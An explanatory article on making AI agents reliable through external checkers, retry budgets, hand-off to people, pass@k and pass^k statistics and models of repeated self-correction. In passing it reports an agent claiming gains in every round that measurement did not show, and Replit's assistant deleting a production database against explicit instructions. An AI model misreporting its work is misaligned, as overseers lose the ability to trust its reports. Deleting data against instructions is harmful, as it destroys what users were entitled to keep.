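# Reliability of autonomous agents whose first attempt is often wrong: repeated attempts, retry budgets and hand-off to people

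## How can a system be reliable when its first attempt is often wrong?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task over many steps. The model reads its instructions, calls a tool (such as a file search, test run or database query), reads the output and picks the next step, until it has a result or runs out of time. Agents answer customers' questions, do research and write software. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that mistakes can spread and compound because each step changes the files or records that the next step starts from. The same agent can also fix a bug on one run and miss it on the next.

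Builders who expect wrong first attempts put the agent inside a loop. Something checks the work, the agent tries again if the check fails, and a person takes over when further tries stop helping. The reliability of the loop is a separate question from how good the agent is, and much of it can be calculated.

### One bug, step by step

In an example adapted from Anthropic's guide, a website has a bug that lets people log in with an empty password. The agent gets the bug report and a copy of the code. It finds the login code, edits a few lines and submits the changes as a patch. That is one attempt, a complete try at the task from instructions to a result that can be checked.

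The next part is the checker, called a "verifier" in many papers, which accepts or rejects the result. It can be a set of tests, a second model or a person. Here it consists of two tests, one that tries to log in with an empty password and one that tries with no password value. If the patch blocks the empty password but not the missing one, the second test fails and the checker rejects the patch.

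The check has to run outside the agent, because an agent's own final message is weak evidence. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent may say it has booked the flight, but success depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, cites an experiment by Park and Choi in which an agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, though measurement showed no gain, or a loss, in 56% of them.

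The agent then tries again. The loop can restart it from the bug report or give it the failed test so that it can correct its earlier patch. Jarmak favours giving it the failed test, arguing that a retry with the same prompt and files gives the model nothing new to work from.

The loop also needs a stopping point. A retry budget is a preset limit on further attempts, which operators can measure in tries, money, time or share of traffic. When the budget runs out, or earlier if the same failure keeps coming back, the agent stops and hands off the task, which means passing it to a person along with its current state and history.

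### Three ways a task can end

A task that goes through this loop ends in one of three ways: the checker accepts a right result, the checker accepts a wrong result, or a person gets the task. The second outcome is a wrong acceptance (a "false positive" in many papers). In the login example, a patch that rejects everyone without a password would pass both tests. If some of the staff sign in with a hardware key and have no password, that patch locks them out, and nobody finds out until they complain. Wrong acceptances can also have more mundane causes. For example, a test program can report success after finding no tests to run, as Jarmak warns.

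In an invented but plausible example, 100 bugs enter the loop and the agent's first patch is right for 60 of them.

| First attempt | Checker accepts | Checker rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 57 | 3 | 60 |
| Wrong | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Total | 61 | 39 | 100 |

So 39 bugs go back for another attempt, including three whose patches were correct. Of the 61 accepted patches, 4 are wrong, or about 6.6%, compared with 40% without a checker.

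The system's success rate, the share of bugs for which it delivers a correct patch, counts a wrong acceptance and a hand-off as the same failure. If every rejected bug goes straight to a person, the system scores 57%. Without the checker, it would accept every patch and score 60%, because the checker also rejects three good patches. The checker therefore lowers the score even though it turns 36 wrong acceptances into hand-offs. A hand-off takes up part of a person's afternoon, while a wrong acceptance leaves a faulty patch in the product that looks finished.

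Measurements show the same split. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, gave four models 50 real bugs from open-source Python projects, with five runs per model on each bug. GPT-5 submitted a patch in every run, and 44% of its runs passed the project's tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a patch in only 70% of its runs, and 50% of all its runs passed. The two success rates are six points apart, yet GPT-5 produced a wrong patch in 56% of runs and Gemini in 20%. Newer models have replaced both, so the exact rates are dated.

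Gemini never submitted anything on five bugs. On all five, a simple detector found it repeating the same few commands, and on four it ran to about the limit of 250 steps. Mehta describes this failure to submit as honest abstention, which seems generous, since Gemini was stuck more than it was holding back. Still, an operator can see that an agent is stuck and give the bug to someone else.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that an agent that fails on a fixed, recognisable set of tasks can have the same average score as one that fails unpredictably. A manager can give the tasks the first agent fails to people from the start, but can't divide the work this way with the second.

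### pass@k and pass^k

Two measures describe what happens over several attempts at the same task. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. For an agent that is right 70% of the time, with three independent attempts:

pass@3 = 1 − 0.3³ = 97.3%

pass^3 = 0.7³ = 34.3%

Both figures describe the same agent, and which one matters depends on what happens to the other attempts. Pass@k matters when a checker picks one result and discards the rest. It is an upper limit, which the system reaches only if the checker recognises a correct result whenever there is one. When every run counts, as with an agent that must handle each customer's refund correctly, the relevant figure is pass^k. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for this kind of work and kept pass@k for tasks such as writing code with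 good tests.

In practice nobody knows the 70% beforehand, so evaluators run the agent n times on each task and count the successes, c. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) supplied the usual estimator for pass@k, with 200 samples per problem, and Yao and colleagues gave the matching one for pass^k. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, the estimates for one task are:

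pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Evaluators then average over the tasks. If seven of ten runs succeed, there are 120 ways to choose three of the ten. All three runs succeeded in 35 of these, which gives a pass^3 of 29.2%, and all three failed in one, which gives a pass@3 of 99.2%. Both results differ from the exact figures above because ten runs are a small sample, but the formulas give the correct values on average over many such samples.

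### Dependable systems from undependable parts

Engineers had this problem long before language models. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures published in 1956, the mathematician John von Neumann (1952) asked how to build a computing machine out of parts that sometimes fail. In the simplest version, every part gives a wrong output with a small probability ε, independently of the others. If nothing corrects these errors, they build up until the machine is unreliable. For example, a memory cell might keep one bit by passing it round a loop, with a 1% chance of flipping it on each pass. By von Neumann's formula, it holds the right bit only 57% of the time after 100 passes, not much better than a coin toss.

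The remedy was to build three copies and let the majority decide. If each copy is wrong with probability η, the vote goes wrong when two or three copies are wrong together, which has probability 3η² − 2η³. The part that counts the votes can fail too, so the error after the vote is

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

If this is repeated at every stage, the error settles a little above ε, provided that ε is below 1/6. For example, parts that fail 8% of the time give a final error of about 10%. If ε is 1/6 or more, each stage adds errors faster than voting removes them, and the output approaches 50% error.

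The voting still helps, because without it the error would climb towards 50% in a long computation. The error has a floor because a machine's output cannot be more reliable than the last component, which produces it. In an agent loop, the checker is in that position. Von Neumann got past the floor by carrying every signal on a bundle of parallel lines, so that no single part determined the output. For parts that fail 0.5% of the time, this took bundles of around 20,000 lines, which he conceded in the lectures was impractical with the technology of the day.

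A good checker helps an agent more than voting does. On a yes-or-no question, if three independent answers are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78.4% of the time. A perfect checker would find a right answer among the three 97.3% of the time. Two correct patches for the same bug may also look quite different, so often no answer has a majority.

The recovery block is a closer ancestor of the agent loop. Melliar-Smith (1983) analysed it for NASA in *Development of Software Fault-Tolerance Techniques*, with flight-control programs in mind. The program runs its main routine and then an acceptance test. If the test fails, the program restores its memory to the earlier state and runs a different routine written for the same job. If every routine fails, the block reports an error to the part of the program that called it. Melliar-Smith calculates the chance of an undetected error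 separately from the chance of a reported one. For an agent, these correspond to wrong acceptance and hand-off.

One sample program in the report sorts a list. Its test accepts the output if the numbers are in order and their sum has not changed, because a full comparison with the original list would take more computation. A broken routine that turned 4, 1 into 2, 3 would pass.

The approach depends on two conditions, and that example breaks the first, that something must detect the failures. The second is that the failures must not all happen together. Melliar-Smith lists both among the method's assumptions and regards independence as the doubtful one. If the specification is wrong, every routine will have the same error, and the test, written from the same specification, will accept the wrong results. Recovery blocks do nothing against such faults. Von Neumann also assumed independence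 because it was simpler, and called the alternative "a good deal more realistic".

Correlated failures, which tend to occur together, change the sums above. Suppose an agent succeeds every time on 70 of 100 tasks and fails every time on the other 30. Its average is still 70%, but pass@3 and pass^3 are both 70% too, because the second and third attempts add no successes. Real agents fall somewhere between this and full independence. For 19 of the 50 bugs in Mehta's runs, GPT-5 submitted five patches and all five failed. Independent failures at its average rate would have produced about three such bugs.

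### What another attempt costs

In the 100-bug example, the agent could make a second attempt at the 39 bugs whose patches were rejected. If the agent and the checker did as well on these as on the full hundred, the number of correct, accepted patches would rise from 57 to about 79, and hand-offs would fall from 39 to about 15. This assumption is generous, since the rejected bugs are mostly the harder ones. The second round would also require money and waiting time for 39 more attempts, and it would add one or two wrong acceptances, because the checker can mistakenly accept a bad patch on any attempt.

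Whether the second round is worthwhile depends on the consequences of a wrong acceptance. If a person needs half an hour for each hand-off, the second round saves about 12 hours of work and adds an average of 1.6 wrong acceptances. Ignoring computing costs, it is worthwhile if finding and repairing a wrong acceptance takes less than about seven and a half hours. That is easily enough time for a badly worded help page, but it may not be for a hole in a login system.

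Checking the finished result cannot prevent harm that an agent does during the attempt. In July 2025, for example, Replit's coding assistant deleted a customer's production database against explicit instructions. Rabanser and colleagues use this case to argue for measuring the severity of failures separately from their number.

People's attention is also limited, and spending more money does not quickly increase it. Jarmak observes that large organisations were already short of reviewers before agents began producing changes to review. Fifteen hand-offs in every hundred tasks can be more than a team has time for, and a reviewer who skims to keep up will, like any other checker, accept some wrong work.

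## How much does another fresh attempt help?

In the second round of the 100-bug example, the agent fixed 60% of the rejected bugs, the same share as it had fixed of the full hundred. Real agents do much worse on the bugs left over from their first attempt.

A fresh attempt starts from a clean copy of the task, and the agent knows nothing of the attempts before it. (Showing it the failed attempt changes the sums, and comes later.) Suppose for now that the checker is perfect, so that one right result among the attempts is enough. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and

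pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

An agent with p = 30% would solve 51% of tasks within two attempts, 66% within three and 97% within ten. Under this formula, the next attempt always has the same 30% chance, so the only loss from a failure is time and money.

### Why the formula promises too much

The formula holds for a single task with a fixed p, but it is wrong when p is an average over many tasks, which is usually the only figure people have. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an example with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, and 128 problems from the MATH mathematics test. The model's average success rate is 27% per attempt, so by the formula ten attempts should solve 1 − 0.73^10, or 96%, of the problems. Applying the formula to each problem's own success rate, estimated from 10,000 samples, and averaging the results gives 61%.

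The gap comes mostly from 44 problems that the model almost never solves, even with ten attempts. The other 84 problems account for almost all of the 27% average. The model solves many of these within the first few attempts, so further attempts at them add nothing.

When tasks differ in difficulty, using their average success rate as p in the independence formula always overestimates pass@k. Raising a task's chance of success per attempt from 0 to 30% raises its pass@10 from 0 to 97%, but going from 30% to 60% adds less than three points. Easy tasks therefore can't make up for hard ones, and a mixed set has a lower pass@k than a uniform set with the same average (an example of Jensen's inequality).

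The same spread in difficulty raises pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites a result from τ-bench, the customer-service test, in which GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of retail tasks in one attempt and on 25% in all eight attempts. The paper labels the second figure "pass@8", but it is pass^8. If every attempt had an independent 61% chance of success, all eight would succeed only 2% of the time. GPT-4o did better because it got some of the tasks right nearly every time.

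### The odds after k failures

A failed attempt is evidence that the task is one of the hard ones. Putting a number on this takes a model of how difficulty varies, and a common choice is the Beta distribution, which describes a quantity between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. A task picked at random has success rate p with a density proportional to

p^(α−1) (1 − p)^(β−1),

and the average success rate is α/(α + β). The sum α + β controls the spread. If it is large, nearly all tasks have about the same p. If it is small, most tasks are either close to hopeless or close to certain.

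A task with success rate p is still unsolved after k attempts with probability (1 − p)^k. By Bayes' rule, multiplying the density by this factor gives the distribution of p among the tasks that remain:

p^(α−1) (1 − p)^(β+k−1).

This is another Beta distribution, with β + k in place of β. Its average is therefore

α / (α + β + k),

and that is the chance that the next attempt succeeds after k failures.

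With α = 0.3 and β = 0.7, the average success rate is 30%, and about 35% of tasks have a success rate below 5%. The odds then fall quickly:

| Attempt | Chance of success if all earlier attempts failed | Solved so far | Solved so far under independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 15% | 40.5% | 51% |
| 3 | 10% | 46% | 66% |
| 4 | 7.5% | 50% | 76% |
| 10 | 3% | 62% | 97% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 81% | over 99.9% |

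Out of 100 tasks, the first attempt solves 30, the second solves 10 or 11 of the remaining 70, and the third solves about six more. Each attempt solves fewer tasks because the easy tasks have already been solved and most of the remaining ones are hard, not because the agent gets worse.

An operator can fit this curve from the success rate on first attempts and the success rate on one rerun of the failed tasks. If these are 30% and 15%, then α/(α + β) = 0.3 and α/(α + β + 1) = 0.15, which gives α + β = 1 and the table above. If the rerun also succeeds about 30% of the time, the tasks are about equally hard and the independence formula is adequate.

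After many attempts, the share of unsolved tasks shrinks roughly in proportion to k^(−α), where k is the number of attempts. With α = 0.3, halving that share takes about ten times as many attempts. These parameters are only an illustration, but they give 62% of tasks solved within ten attempts, close to the 61% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH.

The Beta model's weakness is that it gives nearly every task some chance of success, however small, so it predicts that enough attempts will solve everything. Iyengar tested it on the records of 175 agent systems that developers had submitted to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, counting each system as one attempt. All 175 systems had failed on the same 26 issues. The Beta forecasts were off by 3.8 points on average, against 2.2 for a version that allowed for impossible tasks.

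Some tasks are impossible for reasons unrelated to the agent's skill. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the live dashboard for the measurements by Rabanser and colleagues, reports that one of the team's agent frameworks failed on every task with an Excel file because of a missing import. Rabanser and colleagues also dropped 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench after an earlier audit found faults such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. Retrying can't fix a missing import, so a person should look at a few of the tasks that always fail before anyone pays for more attempts.

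### From one attempt to ten thousand

AlphaCode's developers found gains from drawing up to a million samples per problem in programming contests. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) later studied repeated sampling more broadly in *Large Language Monkeys*. They drew 10,000 samples per problem on mathematics and programming tests, and made 250 complete agent runs per issue on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues whose fixes touch a single file. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of these issues in one run and 56% within 250 runs. The best system of the time solved 43% in a single run.

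These gains are smaller than the independence formula predicts. Five independent attempts, each with a 15.9% chance of success, would have solved 58% of the issues. DeepSeek solved 29.6% in five attempts and needed 250 to reach 56%.

On MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 82.9% of the 128 problems within 100 samples and all but two within 10,000, so it eventually solved most of the problems it almost always got wrong. These results need to be read with caution because the scoring checks only the final answer. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, went from 0.27% to 57% over 10,000 samples, and many of its correct answers were probably lucky guesses. On programming contests, where a guess is unlikely to pass the tests, no Pythia model solved a single problem in 10,000 samples.

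Brown and colleagues found that pass@k often follows the curve exp(a·k^b), where a and b are negative numbers fitted to the data. For large k this is close to 1 + a·k^b, so the unsolved share falls as a power of k. The Beta model predicts the same slow decline, with α in place of −b. Picking out the one right answer among thousands is a separate problem that depends on the checker.

A model that usually fails on its first attempt may gain a lot from further attempts, or nothing. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight reasoning models on addition and multiplication in base 10 and base 7, with numbers of one to ten digits. Each model attempted 50 problems of each kind, 32 times each. The smallest model, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, got 8% of three-digit base-7 additions right on the first attempt and 98% right at least once in 32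 attempts. On base-7 multiplications with seven or more digits, it got none right in 32 attempts.

If each attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, the model would solve 93% of the additions within 32 attempts. It solved 98%, so the additions must have been about equally hard for it. The 93% should be a ceiling, and the measured rate is higher only because the 8% is a rough estimate, based on four right answers out of 50. R1-14B, a larger model in the same family, shows the more usual pattern. Its success rate on six-digit base-7 multiplications rose from 14% on one attempt to 84% within 32, compared with the 99% expected if attempts were independent.

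A first-attempt score of 8% could therefore come from a model that has some chance of solving every problem, or from one that always solves the same few. One run per task isn't enough to distinguish these cases. A second run starts to separate them, and is an inexpensive test to make before setting a retry budget.

### Long tasks

Fresh attempts are wasteful on tasks with several parts, because one run has to get every part right. If two parts each succeed half the time, independently, a single run solves both 25% of the time, and at least one of four runs does so 68% of the time. An agent that could keep a finished part and make up to four attempts at each would solve both 88% of the time.

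Liu and colleagues also gave the models pairs of unrelated mathematics problems and counted a run as successful only if both answers were right. GPT-OSS-120B, the best of the eight models, solved 19.6% of the pairs in one run, 36.8% within eight runs and 38.4% within 128. Sampling settings varied with the number of runs, so small differences mean little, but the gains had clearly levelled off after eight runs.

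Khanal and colleagues measured how agents' success changes with task length. They ran ten open-weight models three times on each of 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing. Average success fell from 76.3% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 52.1% on tasks that take two hours or more. Most of the drop was already present on tasks of five to 30 minutes, where success averaged 59.8%.

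Human working time is a crude measure of how long a task is for an agent. A document task that takes a person most of an hour may need only four to eight tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for a software task that takes a person the same time. On a score that gives credit for partly finished work, software tasks dropped from 0.90 for the shortest to 0.44 for the longest, while document processing tasks dropped only from 0.74 to 0.71.

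Khanal and colleagues argue that as tasks get longer, success falls faster than it would if each step failed independently, because an agent that goes wrong early tends to stay wrong. If so, that favours fresh attempts, since starting over discards the early mistake. Their evidence for the faster fall is mixed, though. In one of their examples, Qwen3 30B scored 22% on long tasks, against a predicted 33%, but 34% on the longest tasks, a rise that a steady build-up of errors can't produce.

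### Agents on their second run

Few operators will pay for 250 runs, so the first few matter most. In *AOI*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran an agent based on Qwen3-14B, a small open model, five times on each of 86 tasks that involved detecting, locating, explaining or repairing a staged fault in cloud software. The share of tasks solved at least once rose from 31.4% after one run to 51.2% after two, 58.1% after three and 66.3% after five. The second run solved 17 of the 59 tasks that the first had missed, the third solved 6 of the remaining 42, and the last two together solved 7 of the remaining 36.

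The second run looks almost as good as the first partly because the first happened to score below the five-run average of 38.6%. If each attempt had an independent 38.6% chance of success, five attempts would have solved 91% of the tasks, far above the actual 66.3%. The detection tasks also make the agent look better than it is. It got all 32 right within five runs, but random guesses on a yes-or-no question would include the right answer within five tries 97% of the time.

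For stronger agents, the value of a second run is hidden in a measure that Rabanser and colleagues call outcome consistency. They ran 15 models, the newest from mid-2026, five times on each of 165 general-assistant tasks from a test called GAIA and on the 26 sound airline tasks from τ-bench. If a share p of the five runs succeeds, the task scores

(2p − 1)².

A task's score is 1 when all five runs agree and 0.04 when they split three to two. (A formula error in an early version of the paper gave every split a zero.) The agent's consistency, C, is its average score over tasks.

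Since (2p − 1)² equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), this score also contains p(1 − p), the chance that one attempt fails and the next succeeds. That is exactly what a second attempt adds to the success rate. After a correction for having only five runs, the gain is

(5/16)(1 − C).

The most accurate agent on the dashboard succeeds 80.0% of the time and has a consistency of 0.85. By this formula, a second attempt would raise its success rate by about 4.7 percentage points, compared with about 16 if the attempts were independent. A second attempt would therefore fix only about 23% of its failures. Another agent, with a success rate of 50.3% and a consistency of 0.55, would gain about 14 points, compared with 25 if the attempts were independent.

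These gains may be on the low side because Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, to zero for the models that allowed it. With more randomness, second attempts might differ more from the first and fix more failures.

Knowing which results to doubt would help in choosing which tasks to run again. After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, and scored these ratings in two ways. Calibration measures whether, for example, results with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Discrimination is the chance that a successful run has a higher confidence rating than a failed one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Calibration has improved in recent models. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench, but not on GAIA. On Princeton's dashboard, the most accurate agent scores only 0.54 for discrimination,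 so its confidence barely helps to identify the tasks it should retry.

On easy questions, a high score on a single try doesn't show whether the few failures are random or would recur on the same questions. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* describes a set of 544 elementary text and image questions, meant to test whether models answer the questions and slight variations on them correctly every time. Suppose a model answers 97% of such questions correctly on a single try, but only 85% of them correctly every time over several tries.

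The stricter score is 85% because the misses are scattered over 15% of the questions. If they always fell on the same questions, it would also be 97%. The model gets the questions in that 15% right about four times in five, so a second attempt would often succeed, provided that a check caught the first error.

### Programs that fail together

A different model might succeed where another run of the same one would fail. Engineers tried this idea long ago with human programmers and called it N-version programming. Separate teams write the same program from one specification, the versions run side by side, and the majority result becomes the output. The method's reliability depends on how often the versions fail together.

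Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a missile-defence problem, and the researchers ran every version on a million inputs. Each version was right on more than 99% of them, but 1,255 inputs made at least two versions fail, far more than would be expected if the failures were independent.

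Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, had shown that teams can work entirely separately and still produce this pattern. Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on a given input. Some inputs are harder than others, so θ varies. Two versions chosen at random both fail with probability

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ),

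where E is the average over inputs and Var is the variance. Independence gives only the term (E[θ])². The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so the teams don't need to share a bug, or even a way of thinking, for their programs to fail together.

The same equation applies to two runs of one agent. In the Beta example, the average failure rate is 0.7 and the variance is 0.105, so both runs fail with probability 0.7² + 0.105 = 59.5%. At least one succeeds with probability 40.5%, as shown in the table.

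### When a different model helps more

For two different models, the covariance of their failure rates replaces the variance. It is large if both tend to fail the same tasks, and can be negative if each does well on tasks the other tends to fail. In practice, the important comparison is between the new model and another run of the old one, on tasks the old one has failed.

In the Beta example, the first model's next attempt has a 15% chance of success after one failure and a 7.5% chance after three. If a second model could solve 10% of the remaining tasks however many times the first had failed, it would be a worse choice than the first for the second attempt but a better one for the fourth, even if it were weaker overall.

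Iyengar proves a more general version. Suppose model A has N attempts per task, some of which could go to model B. Each task gets a weight of (1 − p)^N, where p is A's success rate on it, so the tasks that A would probably leave unsolved count most. Giving B a small share of the attempts helps only if B does better than A on this weighted set. If the two models have the same overall mix of success rates, an even split never does worse than A alone, but the gain shrinks to zero as their success rates on each task converge.

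Two models' success rates often match closely from problem to problem. On MATH, the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-7B have a correlation of 0.80 across problems, and on 38 of the 128 problems, each model succeeds less than 5% of the time. Mixing the two models would add 5 points if they failed independently, but the actual gain was 1.6 points.

In the cloud-diagnosis tests, Qwen3-14B failed to solve 29 of the 86 tasks in any of its five runs. GPT-4o-mini, in the same agent framework, solved 58.1% of all the tasks in a single run, well above Qwen's average, but Yang and colleagues report that it also failed on all 29 tasks that Qwen never solved.

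Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 49 tasks in one run, an overall score of 57.0%, which is almost the same as Qwen's. Qwen solved 20 of the 37 tasks that Sonnet failed. If this count comes from the same five Qwen runs, Sonnet solved 12 of the 29 tasks that Qwen never did, which is more than Qwen gained from its fourth and fifth runs combined. Sonnet ran in a different agent framework, which may explain some of the difference in which tasks the two models solved. Overall scores don't show this difference, so an operator who wants a second model should try the candidates on the tasks that the first one failed.

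## When does repeated correction converge on a right answer?

Extra rounds of correction can make the work worse because each round changes the existing attempt, whereas a fresh attempt leaves earlier ones intact. An agent that gets its own patch back with a failed test may fix the fault, miss it or break something that worked, and the next round starts from the result.

### Systems that settle

Computer scientists have a strict definition of a system that corrects itself. Dijkstra (1974), in *Self-stabilizing systems in spite of distributed control*, considered groups of machines in which each machine can see only its neighbours. He classed each overall state of the group as either legitimate or a fault, and called a group self-stabilising if it always reaches a legitimate state after a finite number of moves, whatever state it starts in and whichever machine moves next. Every move from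 a legitimate state must also lead to a legitimate state.

In one of the paper's examples, machines in a ring have to take turns, so that exactly one may move at a time. Each machine holds a number and can read the number to its left. The first machine may move when the two numbers are equal, and it moves by adding one to its own number (going back to zero after a fixed maximum). Every other machine may move when the two numbers differ, and it moves by copying the number on its left. Suppose three machines hold 2, 0 and 1. The second and third may both move, which is a fault. If the second goes first, it copies the 2 and the ring holds 2, 2, 1. Now only the third may move, and from then on exactly one machine may move at a time.

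An agent loop converges when the work reaches an acceptable state and stays there. Many controllers achieve this by repeatedly comparing the actual state with the desired one. A thermostat does this with temperature. Kubernetes, a system for running programs on many computers, does it with the number of running copies of a program. If an operator asks for five copies and one crashes, a controller counts four and starts another.

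Proofs that a process settles often use a number that improves with every move and can't improve forever. Sorting a list by swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order is a simple example. Each swap reduces the number of out-of-order pairs by one, so the swaps must end, and they end with a sorted list.

Agent loops usually have no measure of error that is guaranteed to shrink with each correction. The count of failing tests may fall from five to two and then rise to four, and the agent may break correct parts of a program while fixing others. The desired state is also harder to measure than a temperature, because it is often a request in plain English.

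### Repair and damage

The simplest model of a correction loop treats each result as either right or wrong. In every round, the loop turns a wrong result into a right one with probability r, the repair rate, and a right result into a wrong one with probability d, the damage rate. If a share s of the results is right before a round, the share afterwards is

s(1 − d) + (1 − s)r.

The share stops changing when damage and repair balance, so that sd = (1 − s)r. This happens at

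s* = r / (r + d).

The starting share doesn't appear in this formula. It affects only how the share approaches s*, because each round multiplies the distance from s* by 1 − r − d. The table shows two loops that start with 70% of results right and repair 30% of wrong results per round.

| Round | Right, if d = 5% | Right, if d = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% |
| 1 | 75.5% | 65% |
| 2 | 79.1% | 62.5% |
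| 3 | 81.4% | 61.3% |
| Limit | 86% | 60% |

In the second loop, a wrong result is more likely to be fixed than a right one is to be broken, but the loop still lowers accuracy because the agent starts with more right results than wrong ones. The first round fixes 9 results in every 100 and breaks 14. An agent that started with 40% of its results right would gain from the same loop.

Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) saw a similar pattern in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, where Claude Sonnet 4 reviewed coding agents' work in progress and pointed out mistakes. The reviews raised the success rate of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, from 48.2% to 52.4%, but lowered that of the stronger Qwen3.6-27B from 66.6% to 63.4%.

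Individual results keep changing even after the share of right results settles at its limit. In the first loop, about four results in every hundred still go from right to wrong in each round, and about four others go from wrong to right, so whether a user gets a right result depends partly on when the loop stops. Right results are certain to stay right only if the damage rate is zero. In that case, the share of right results rises towards 100% for any repair rate above zero.

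Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived this model and tested it on eight language models and eight sets of questions and tasks. They estimated r and d by asking each question again once, and the resulting predictions for five rounds closely matched the measured accuracy. When they artificially changed the starting accuracy, the final accuracy stayed the same. When a perfect checker kept right answers from being changed, accuracy climbed towards 100%. *MarkovScale* (2026) uses the same model to predict the results of repeated revision.

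Accuracy can settle at a level not much higher than where it began. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) found no consistent gain from repeated rounds of correction, whatever the model's size or the prompt. A model might correct a mistake in the first round and add a different one in the third. On multiple-choice questions, a model that had picked a wrong option seldom switched to the right one later, so the repair rate was low.

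The model's main weakness is that it uses one repair rate and one damage rate for every task and every round. Hard tasks have lower repair rates than easy ones, so r should fall as the loop solves the easy ones, just as the value of a fresh attempt does. Yang and colleagues also showed the language model only its latest answer in each round. An agent that can see its whole history may behave differently in round five than in round one.

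### Fixing bugs that aren't there

*If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon, 2026) measured both rates on a mix of correct and incorrect C++ programs that people had submitted to programming contests, 40 for each of 20 problems. In each round, a model read the current version, looked for bugs and made changes, and the researchers then ran tests on the result. The model didn't see the tests, any earlier version or a description of what the program was for. It returned the whole file in one setup, and in the other it replaced one block of lines to fix the most important bug.

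| Model and type of edit | Wrong programs repaired per round | Right programs damaged per round |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one block | 2.3% | 29.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whole file | 10.1% | 16.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, one block | 0.4% | 42.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, whole file | 1.9% | 9.9% |

The repair rates come from runs that began with a wrong program, and the damage rates from runs that began with a right one. In these runs, the models always output the most likely next word. With more randomness, whole-file edits damaged only about 1.5% of right programs per round. If that rate applied equally to all right programs, about 22% would still be undamaged after 100 rounds.

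These figures come from small models working without feedback, so they are closer to a worst case than to the performance of a current coding agent. When the models were told to find bugs but not given a definition of a bug, they kept reporting bugs in correct programs.

Some runs returned to earlier versions of the program. In one, Gemini changed a length calculation from l − k + 1 to l − k, then changed it back in the next round. Its explanation for the first change supported l − k + 1, the version it was removing. A model that always picks the most likely word and is given only the current program will repeat such a cycle forever. Some cycles alternated between a right and a wrong program. A retry loop can detect exact repeats by storing a hash of every version and stopping when one recurs.

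### Security checks that come and go

Repeated correction should work better when the model receives its test results. In *Does Fixing Break Security?*, Agyekum and Santos (2026) had Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large write Terraform code, which describes the servers, networks and permissions a company wants from a cloud provider. In each of up to five rounds, the scanner Checkov looked for security faults such as unencrypted storage, and the model then received the errors. The 458 tasks, run with various prompts and settings, produced 5,968 sequences of code versions.

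The average share of checks passed rose from 73.2% at the start to 83.4% after four rounds, then fell to 82.6%. Sequences that passed every check stopped early, so these averages cover a changing set of tasks. In 24.8% of the 4,440 rounds with scan results before and after, at least one check went from pass to fail, for a total of 2,639 regressions. Later rounds fixed 36.6% of these, usually in the next round.

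The count of 2,639 regressions is too high because one check can apply to several parts of the code. If one storage bucket is encrypted and another isn't, the check both passes and fails, so the count includes a regression even when neither bucket has changed. A strict count, which requires the check to go from passing everywhere to failing everywhere, gives 282 regressions, in 5.2% of rounds. This count is too low because it misses real faults, such as one of two encrypted buckets becoming unencrypted.

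Agyekum and Santos also found that checks switched back and forth between pass and fail in 28.5% of sequences, most often checks on access permissions. Any check that does this must go from pass to fail at some point, yet only 13.8% of sequences had a regression, even on the broad count. The two figures must follow different counting rules, perhaps because the regression count skips rounds in which the code was too broken to scan. Checks probably do switch back and forth, but how often is uncertain.

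### When a flag is worth a retry

A correction loop can revise only selected answers. In *Detection Is Not Enough*, Hegde (2026) had LLaMA-2-7B, a weak model from 2023, answer 1,319 school mathematics questions, and it got 367 right. A detector then checked the written working for signs of a problem and flagged 540 answers for a retry. Of these, 473 were wrong and 67 were right.

The retries corrected 58 of the wrong answers (12.3%) but made 50 of the right ones wrong (74.6%). The net gain from 540 retries was eight questions, which could easily be due to chance.

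If π is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, replacing them all with retries helps only if πr > (1 − π)d, or

π > d / (r + d).

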